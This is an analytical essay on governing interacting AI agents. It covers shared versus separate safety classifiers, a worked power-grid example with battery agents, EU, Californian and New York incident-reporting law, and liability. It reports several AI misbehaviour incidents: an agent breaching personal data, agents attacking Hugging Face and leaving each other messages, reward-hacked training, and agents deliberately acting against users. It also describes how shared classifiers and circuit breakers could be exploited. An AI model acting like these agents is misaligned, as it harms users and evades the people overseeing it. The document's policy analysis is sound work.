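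Incident reports can help organisations look for weaknesses that have been exploited elsewhere. Spain's data protection agency has received its first report of a personal data breach allegedly carried out by an AI agent, according to Biometric Update's *Agents are going rogue*. The agent found weaknesses, logged in, changed personal data and gained access to invoices. A single report cannot establish how common such breaches are. Tomašev and colleagues would let only vetted people and monitoring systems see incident reports, because publishing the weaknesses could also help attackers.

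Resilience limits the damage even if nobody knows who or what caused it. A hospital that can work on paper for a day is better prepared for both a hacker and a faulty update. Hammond and colleagues recommend ways to undo agents' actions and want important systems to fail gradually instead of all at once. They also point out that some parts of society work only because people are slow and few in number. An office that copes with 100 complaints a day could collapse if agents sent it 100,000, even if every complaint were honest.

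Some experimental evidence supports resilience as a safeguard. In Rehm's fishing simulation, a shared reserve helped more groups survive without starvation, but most groups with a reserve still lost at least one agent.

### When one safeguard weakens another

A single classifier used by every AI company could stop more misuse but would fail everywhere at once. Suppose ten companies have separate classifiers, and each independently misses 10 per cent of attacks. A hacker who tries all ten companies has a 65 per cent chance of getting through at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If all ten shared a better classifier that missed only 5 per cent, the hacker's chance would fall to 5 per cent. But every attack that beat the shared classifier would work at all ten companies, whereas only one attack in ten billion would beat all ten separate classifiers.

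Whether companies should share one classifier or use separate ones depends on how the harm grows. Someone planning a biological attack may need only one successful request, so a shared classifier is safer. Separate classifiers are more attractive if the damage depends mainly on how many companies fail together. *From Shield to Target* (2026) also demonstrates that attackers can tie up a shared check and disrupt all the agents that depend on it.

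Trusted access creates a similar problem. If only a few companies are allowed to offer the most capable models, and only to approved customers, hospitals and banks may come to depend on the same suppliers. One supplier's outage could then affect them all. Hugging Face, for example, had to fall back on an open-weight model to analyse the attack on its systems. Essential services could keep a second approved model ready, but they would have to check that it doesn't fail in the same ways as the first.

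A hacker who cannot damage a system directly may be able to shut it down by sending a burst of suspicious activity that triggers its circuit breaker. Tomašev and colleagues would hide the details of monitoring from agents, which makes such an attack harder but may leave honest companies unable to prepare for a halt. Slowing only the suspicious agents first would help, because the attacker would gain less from a false alarm.

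Identifiers can harm privacy. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asks what they mean for the people agents act for. If someone's agent books a medical appointment, contacts a lawyer and donates to a political party, a single permanent identifier could connect all three. A different identifier for each service would protect the person better, but a market regulator would then find it harder to notice that many agents have the same owner, unless it could look up the connection.

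Safety checks also take time and money. Tomašev and colleagues warn that careful agents may lose business to faster, cheaper ones. They suggest safety certificates that let careful companies charge more, but this works only if customers value the certificates. A legal duty on every company would be more direct.

### A power grid run by several companies' agents

Suppose several companies' agents control batteries on the same power grid. They release electricity when there is a shortage and store it when there is a surplus. Every minute, each agent corrects 30 per cent of the imbalance it sees, without allowing for what the others will do. With n agents:

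next imbalance = (1 − 0.3n) × current imbalance

A test of one agent would look excellent. It would cut a shortage of 100 megawatts (MW) to 70 and then to 49. Three agents would cut it to 10 in a single minute. But with eight agents, the imbalance would be as follows, with minus signs for a surplus:

100, −140, 196, −274

The swings shrink with six agents and grow with seven, so even a group test would miss the danger if it included too few.

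If no agent could change its output by more than 10 MW a minute, the eight agents would settle into steady swings of about 40 MW, which would still be a nuisance. If each agent divided its response by the number of agents, the shortage would shrink smoothly from 100 MW to 70 MW to 49 MW. A circuit breaker set at 150 MW would stop the agents when the shortage reached 196 MW, but the grid would then need other power to cover the shortage.

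Now suppose the agents work well together, but an intruder with a stolen login makes one company's batteries store power during a shortage. The table compares how the safeguards would perform in the two cases.

| Safeguard | Mutual overreaction | Intruder with a stolen login |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and classifiers | No effect | Help only if the intruder uses a protected model |
| Testing in groups | Finds it with seven or more agents | Helps only if testers try this attack |
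| Limit on each agent's speed | Keeps the swings small | Slows the damage from each hijacked agent |
| Scope sensitivity | Prevents it | No effect |
| Circuit breaker | Stops it after large swings | Acts only if the imbalance becomes large |
| Identifier alone | No effect | Accepts the stolen login |
| Pre-approved "flight plan" | Helps only if it limits the response | Can block storage during a shortage |
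| Activity records and incident reports | Help afterwards | Help afterwards |
| Spare power | Covers some of the shortage | Covers some of the shortage |

An identifier alone would not detect either problem. Records and reports would not stop either one in time, but they could help the operator prevent a repeat.

Nearly all the safeguards in the table would not prevent some failures. If all the companies relied on similar models to forecast demand, an unusually cold evening might leave every battery empty when people needed power. There would be no intruder and no sudden swing for a circuit breaker to detect. More varied forecasts might help, but Kim and colleagues found that models' errors are correlated, so spare power is a safer protection.

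An intruder could also exploit the agents' overreaction without controlling any of them. Hammond and colleagues cite 2019 work by Raman and co-authors showing that coordinated misinformation about energy use can destabilise a grid and even cause blackouts, though that work did not involve AI agents. In the example with eight agents, a false report of a 100 MW shortage would make them release 240 MW that nobody needed, causing growing swings. If each agent divided its response by eight, the same report would release only 30 MW. The operator could reduce the danger further by checking reports against the grid's electrical frequency, which falls when there is a real shortage.

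## Why technical measures and law need each other

The eight battery agents in the power-grid example would stop causing swings if each divided its response by eight. If only one company did this, the other seven agents would still overreact and the swings would still grow by about 14 per cent a minute. If two companies did it, the swings would shrink. But those two would sell much less electricity, while the other six would get a stable grid at no cost, so every company would prefer to leave it to the others.

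A rule for all eight companies would solve this, but only if somebody could check it. A rule such as "do not destabilise the grid" would be useless, because each company could blame the others. The grid operator could check a rule such as "correct no more than 3.75 per cent of the imbalance each minute" against each company's meter. Engineers have to work out that number, and a regulator has to enforce it.

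Critch and Russell tell a story about a fictional company, X-corp, that lacks both the technology and the legal obligation to make its system understandable. Its software tests changes to its products, keeps those that attract users, and learns to attract them by making users create problems for each other that only X-corp's tools can solve. Worried employees arrange an outside audit, but the auditors can't make sense of the system. No law requires X-corp to make it understandable, and opponents of the audit argue that no technology could. The auditors find no fault, and X-corp goes on harming its users. A law requiring understandable systems would have failed if nobody knew how to build one, and without such a law X-corp had no reason to pay for one even if somebody did.

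Some invented numbers show how much the law gains from better measurement. Suppose ten companies could each adopt a safeguard that costs $5 million a year and prevents $20 million of damage, spread evenly over all ten. A company that adopts it gets back only $2 million, so it saves $3 million by doing without. If all ten adopt it, each pays $5 million and avoids $20 million of damage. A fine makes compliance worthwhile only if:

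chance of detection × fine > $3 million

To deter violations, the fine has to exceed $300 million if inspectors catch one violation in 100, but only $6 million if better tests let them catch half.

### Food, drugs and algorithms

Critch and Russell think governments will eventually have to regulate algorithms as they regulate food and drugs. They also see a need for one or more institutions to watch how algorithms behave worldwide and judge whether people can still redirect them or shut them down. Both jobs, they argue, need a technical discipline that does not yet exist, drawing on control theory, operations research, economics, law and political theory. As a starting point, they suggest something like Unified Modeling Language, a standard way for software engineers to draw how the parts of a system work with one another and with people.

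The comparison with drugs is a good one in many ways because, as with AI, patients cannot test a medicine themselves, its maker has a reason to play down side effects, and harm may build up slowly. But a developer can change a model every week, while the tablets on sale have the same contents as those in the trial. A drug also has a stated use, while people use a general-purpose model for thousands of things. Trials may also be too slow. The trial by Hong and colleagues lasted only eight weeks, and a newer model came out before it had finished. A regulator can recall a batch of tablets but not the copies of an open-weight model.

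Harm from interacting AI systems is the hardest kind to address through drug-style approval. A drug trial measures what happens to each patient, so it can miss harm that appears only because millions of people take the drug. Antibiotics are the best precedent. A course of antibiotics may cure the patient, but heavy use across a population breeds resistant bacteria, so health authorities try to limit total use of drugs that are safe for each person. A regulator of AI agents would need a similar power to limit how many copies run and where.

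### Accounting for computing power

Critch and Russell suggest that companies produce auditable reports of their computing and communications, as they already do for money and controlled substances. They cite Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation Rand, who told a US Senate committee in April 2023 that companies should report clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips, training runs of more than 10²⁷ bit operations and models with more than 100 billion parameters.

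Training runs of this size are difficult to hide. If one chip performs 10¹⁶ bit operations a second, 10,000 chips would need almost four months to reach Matheny's limit. Legislators have since adopted part of the idea. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and California's main law on advanced AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶.

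Computing power is a sensible basis for deciding which developers to examine first, but a poor way to detect interaction between AI systems. The trading programs of 2010 needed very little computing power. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside an approved test, so a record of computing use would have shown only a large test. A record of communications might have worked better, since agents that are supposed to be isolated should not exchange 70,000 messages and files.

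Critch and Russell want some institution to see a combined global report on interaction between companies. They leave open whether its readers should be the public, government agencies, an international organisation or a professional standards body. The choice matters because a record of which systems contact each other worldwide would also be a powerful surveillance tool. Nobody has built anything like it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an AI Incidents Monitor, but that tracks harm after it has happened.

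### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

As of July 2025, only China and the EU had made incident reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists time limits of two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Most of the Act's rules, including the Commission's enforcement powers, began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU sets timeline for AI transparency rules as deepfake scrutiny escalates*.

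A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. Companies that sign it must always assess four risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists these as loss of control, hacking, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Loss of control is mainly about a model that people can no longer direct, and the other three are mainly about misuse.

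Interaction between AI systems is not one of the four, but an appendix to the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lists it among possible sources of risk. The list includes tendencies to collude, miscoordinate or conflict with other AI systems, and interactions with them in general. A signatory therefore has to consider interaction but has considerable freedom to decide how much it matters. The Act also limits systemic risks to dangers specific to the most capable models, so a cascade among thousands of simple programs would not count as one.

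The code also requires each company to assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking its risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) treats this as the part of the commitment that most needs clarifying. Clearer roles might have helped at OpenAI, where the leaders handling the July outage did not know that agents had been leaving each other messages. But each role is inside a single company, so nobody has the job of watching what happens between two companies' agents.

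OpenAI told the AI Office about the attack on Hugging Face. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act made that incident reportable but may not cover future ones.

### Article 73: one system and one cause?

Article 73 of the Act sets a separate reporting duty for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in critical infrastructure, employment or law enforcement. Providers must normally report a serious incident within 15 days, or within 10 if somebody has died. The limit is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for an incident that unlawfully harms people's collective interests across several countries. The Commission published draft guidance on this duty in September 2025.

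*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) objects that the draft assumes an incident is a single occurrence involving one faulty system. The paper argues that the draft should also recognise harm that emerges when systems interact or that builds up over many events. It also points out that users, researchers and whistleblowers have no structured way to report an incident. Drug regulators, by contrast, accept reports of side effects from doctors and patients.

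The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of "an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to serious harm. A failure counts as a cause if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred without it.

In the grid example with eight agents, each agent does what its maker intended, so it is doubtful whether any has malfunctioned, although the draft lists "unexpected system behaviour" as an example of a malfunction. Causation is also hard to establish. With one agent removed, the other seven still produce growing swings, so each company can claim that the blackout would have happened without its agent. An authority could answer this claim using the words "in its concrete form". A shortage of 100 megawatts grows into swings of more than 1,000 megawatts in seven minutes with eight agents, but takes 25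 minutes with seven. The authority could argue that a blackout 18 minutes later would have been a different event, which would make every company a cause.

A blackout that ends the same evening might fall outside the infrastructure category, which requires the disruption to be irreversible. This is unfortunate, because a cascade that stops in time provides some of the best available evidence about how to prevent a worse one.

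The draft also covers misuse only in part. It limits causation to cases where people use a system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way, so a provider could argue that an inventive attack was not foreseeable.

A small change of wording would help. The OECD's definition of an incident, which the draft quotes in a footnote, covers a "series of events" and "one or more AI systems". Recital 155 of the Act, in the copy published by SpringLex (2024), already calls for providers to analyse interaction with other AI systems, where relevant, when they monitor a product after sale. It would be odd to ask companies to look for such problems but not to report what they find.

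But petrol pricing and share trading are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so Article 73 would not cover two of the critics' examples, the German petrol stations and the Flash Crash, however broadly the Commission defined an incident. Their example of hackers who split an attack into harmless-looking tasks for Claude belongs under the duty for general-purpose models, which the draft expressly does not cover.

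Fernández Ashman and colleagues expected the guidelines to take effect in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since July, moved the duties for high-risk uses to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. Article 73 concerns only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect before then. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, the delay was meant to allow time for technical standards and other support. The EU had passed the law before companies had an agreed way to show compliance, so these duties had to wait for the technical work. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office a larger enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

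### State laws in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risk. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or tell an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a "single incident" involving an advanced model. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The definition covers the worst kinds of misuse and might cover a much larger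 version of the attack on Hugging Face. It does not cover a slow loss of human control like the Production Web, or a crash caused by interacting programs that all follow their owners' instructions.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. In the earlier calculation, a company saved $3 million by skipping a safeguard, so one such fine would not change its decision even if inspectors caught every violation, although bad publicity might.

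New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also focuses on large developers and gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident. The shorter deadline gives other companies more time to look for the same weakness. But neither state requires anyone to study how different developers' agents affect one another.

### Promises, advice and outside evaluators

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. It is voluntary, so a company that breaks it risks embarrassment but not a fine. Anthropic later proposed that Congress let courts stop a model that threatens more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, according to Інше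 ТВ's *Бунт алгоритмів* (2026), a Ukrainian news article.

The US government also tests some models before release. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed to evaluate models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, but the centre's testing standards remained unclear, according to TechTarget's *News brief*. These tests target cybersecurity threats from individual models.

TechTarget also summarises joint guidance on AI agents from CISA, the US National Security Agency and partners in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The agencies warn about agents that gradually collect more permissions than they need and about records that make it hard to see what happened. They strongly advise organisations not to give agents broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. This is sound advice for both kinds of risk, because restricting an agent's access limits the damage it can do if a hacker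 hijacks it or another agent misleads it. But organisations can ignore the advice, and those that do may get more work out of their agents than competitors that follow it.

Outside evaluators working inside AI companies could check some of these promises. In September, Anthropic committed to hosting such evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). An evaluator at OpenAI in May might have followed up the note in which one agent asked others to upload a file, whereas Wijk and colleagues arrived after the attack and had six days to do their work.

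According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR says that for a proper investigation, investigators need to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they could also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. It had already documented 44 incidents in which agents at several companies deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

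The first of these was impossible at OpenAI because the company had deactivated its research model. Under Article 73, a provider must tell the authorities before altering a system in a way that could affect a later study of an incident's causes. A similar rule for models still in testing could require a developer to disconnect a dangerous model but keep a secure copy.

Voluntary access is also weak because the company decides how much outsiders see and whether to invite them back. Evaluators inside one company can't see what its agents do to another company's agents unless both companies let them compare confidential records. Competitors are unlikely to agree to that without legal protection for their secrets.

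| Measure | Legal force in December 2026 | Deliberate misuse | Interaction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Binding | Covers weapons, hacking and manipulation | Counts as a possible source of risk |
| Article 73 of the EU AI Act | Duties for high-risk systems delayed to December 2027 or August 2028 | Covers foreseeable misuse | Covers it only if a system's failure counts as a cause |
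| California's SB 53 | Binding | Covers the most severe kinds | Barely covers it |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Covers severe incidents | Barely covers it |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Relies on each company's controls | Has no mechanism between companies |
| CISA and partners' guidance | Advice | Limits what a hijacked agent can reach | Limits damage but not the interaction itself |
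| Embedded evaluators | Voluntary | Can check a company's safeguards | Can study agents within one company |

### Who pays when many systems contribute

Somebody who sues over a harm usually has to prove that the defendant was at fault and that the fault caused the harm. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds essential gaps in liability for AI agents, especially where the developers of the underlying models are concerned. The EU once planned a directive on AI liability but withdrew it, and the Italian MEP Brando Benifei has discussed the case for a new attempt with Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

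Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, proposes tracing the human choices behind a system through five layers: the system's objective, its training, the way a company deploys it, the user's instructions, and monitoring afterwards. *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*, published by The Brighter Side of News, reports his view that existing legal principles can assign responsibility at each layer. This works well for the attack on Hugging Face, where a training run had rewarded cheating, OpenAI had switched off safeguards, and staff had missed warnings. In the grid case, a court could examine all five layers for each of the eight companies and find no carelessness.

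Courts have dealt with a similar problem. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the plaintiff had cancer that she blamed on a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy, but she could not prove which company had made it. California's Supreme Court allowed her to sue several makers and held that each could owe damages in proportion to its share of the market. A court could similarly divide the damages from a blackout according to how much battery power each company controlled. The comparison is imperfect because a single maker had supplied the drug, whereas the companies' batteries caused the blackout in combination.

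Dividing liability among companies compensates victims but may do little for safety. Suppose a blackout would cause $80 million in damage, shared equally among eight companies, and each company can cut the chance of one by 5 percentage points with a $2 million control. The control would prevent $4 million in expected damage, twice its cost. But it would reduce the company's own expected liability by only $500,000, so the company will not buy it.

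A legal standard can correct this. Suppose only the companies without the control must pay for the damage from a blackout, and together they must pay for all of it. If seven companies have the control and the chance of a blackout is 15 per cent, the eighth faces an expected bill of $12 million, so it would do better to spend the $2 million on the control. A court can apply such a standard only if engineers have established which controls work. If all eight companies comply and the grid fails anyway, the victims receive nothing, so the scheme would also need insurance or a compensation fund.

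Legislators have begun to make lawsuits easier in other ways. California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, stops defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was partly to blame, as companies would if their AI systems interacted and caused harm. According to Інше ТВ, Italy has gone further, and its courts presume that AI caused the harm unless the company shows otherwise. This presumption helps a victim who sues one company, but if eight companies' systems were involved, each company might disprove it by blaming the other seven.

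US Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that the act would expose companies that build or run agents to civil and criminal liability for hacking by those agents. This would close the gap Hutchins described, in which hacking is a crime only if a person does it knowingly, but the act would not apply to a market crash.

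Dickinson Wright reports that one large provider has rewritten its contracts to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a clause moves the cost to the customers, who know least about the model and cannot retrain it.

### The case against new rules

Regulation costs small companies a larger share of their revenue. A compliance bill of $2 million is 20 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $10 million, but 0.02 per cent for one that earns $10 billion. Rules could therefore reduce the number of companies in the industry, which would make correlated failures more likely. California tries to avoid this by applying its heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. That threshold makes sense for misuse of the most capable models, but it is less suitable for risks from interacting systems, because thousands of agents from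 small companies could together cause a cascade.

Critics can also argue that governments know too little to write good rules. The Commission's examples of indirect harm in its Article 73 draft are a mistaken medical scan, a wrong credit score, a patient wrongly classed as low risk and a biased recruitment program. Ten months later, about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face together. A detailed rule based on the earlier examples would not have covered the message board. Governments' limited knowledge is a good reason to be wary of rules that prescribe particular techniques. It is a weaker objection to duties to keep records, report incidents and preserve evidence, because governments would learn what to regulate through them.

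Borders are a harder problem. Critch and Russell warn that privacy laws in Europe and California may only move harmful algorithms elsewhere instead of stopping them. A country can make following its rules a condition of selling to its citizens, but that condition doesn't constrain hackers or a state's own laboratories, which don't need permission to sell. Even domestic rules need staff to enforce them, and Jahangir reports doubts about whether European regulators have enough resources.

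The most serious objection to new rules is that courts can already hold AI companies liable. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a German court's ruling in June 2026 that Google was liable for false statements in its AI search summaries. The court rejected the defence that users can check for themselves. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House also prefers lawsuits to new rules, though experts doubt that US law covers rogue agents. Lawsuits adapt to new facts and cost careful companies little.

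But the German case involved one company, one product and a visible falsehood. Lawsuits are much weaker against a catastrophe, because a company worth $10 billion cannot pay for $100 billion of damage and has no financial reason to fear the last $90 billion. Insurance could help, since an insurer would demand precautions before covering a company. However, Fernández Ashman and colleagues report that the insurers Great American, AIG and W. R. Berkley want to exclude AI liabilities that arise from systemic risks.

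A lawsuit also needs a defendant who did something wrong. After the Flash Crash, regulators approved automatic price limits for every trader without first proving that any of them was at fault. A court would have struggled to impose such limits, because most trading firms could have shown that their programs broke no rule.
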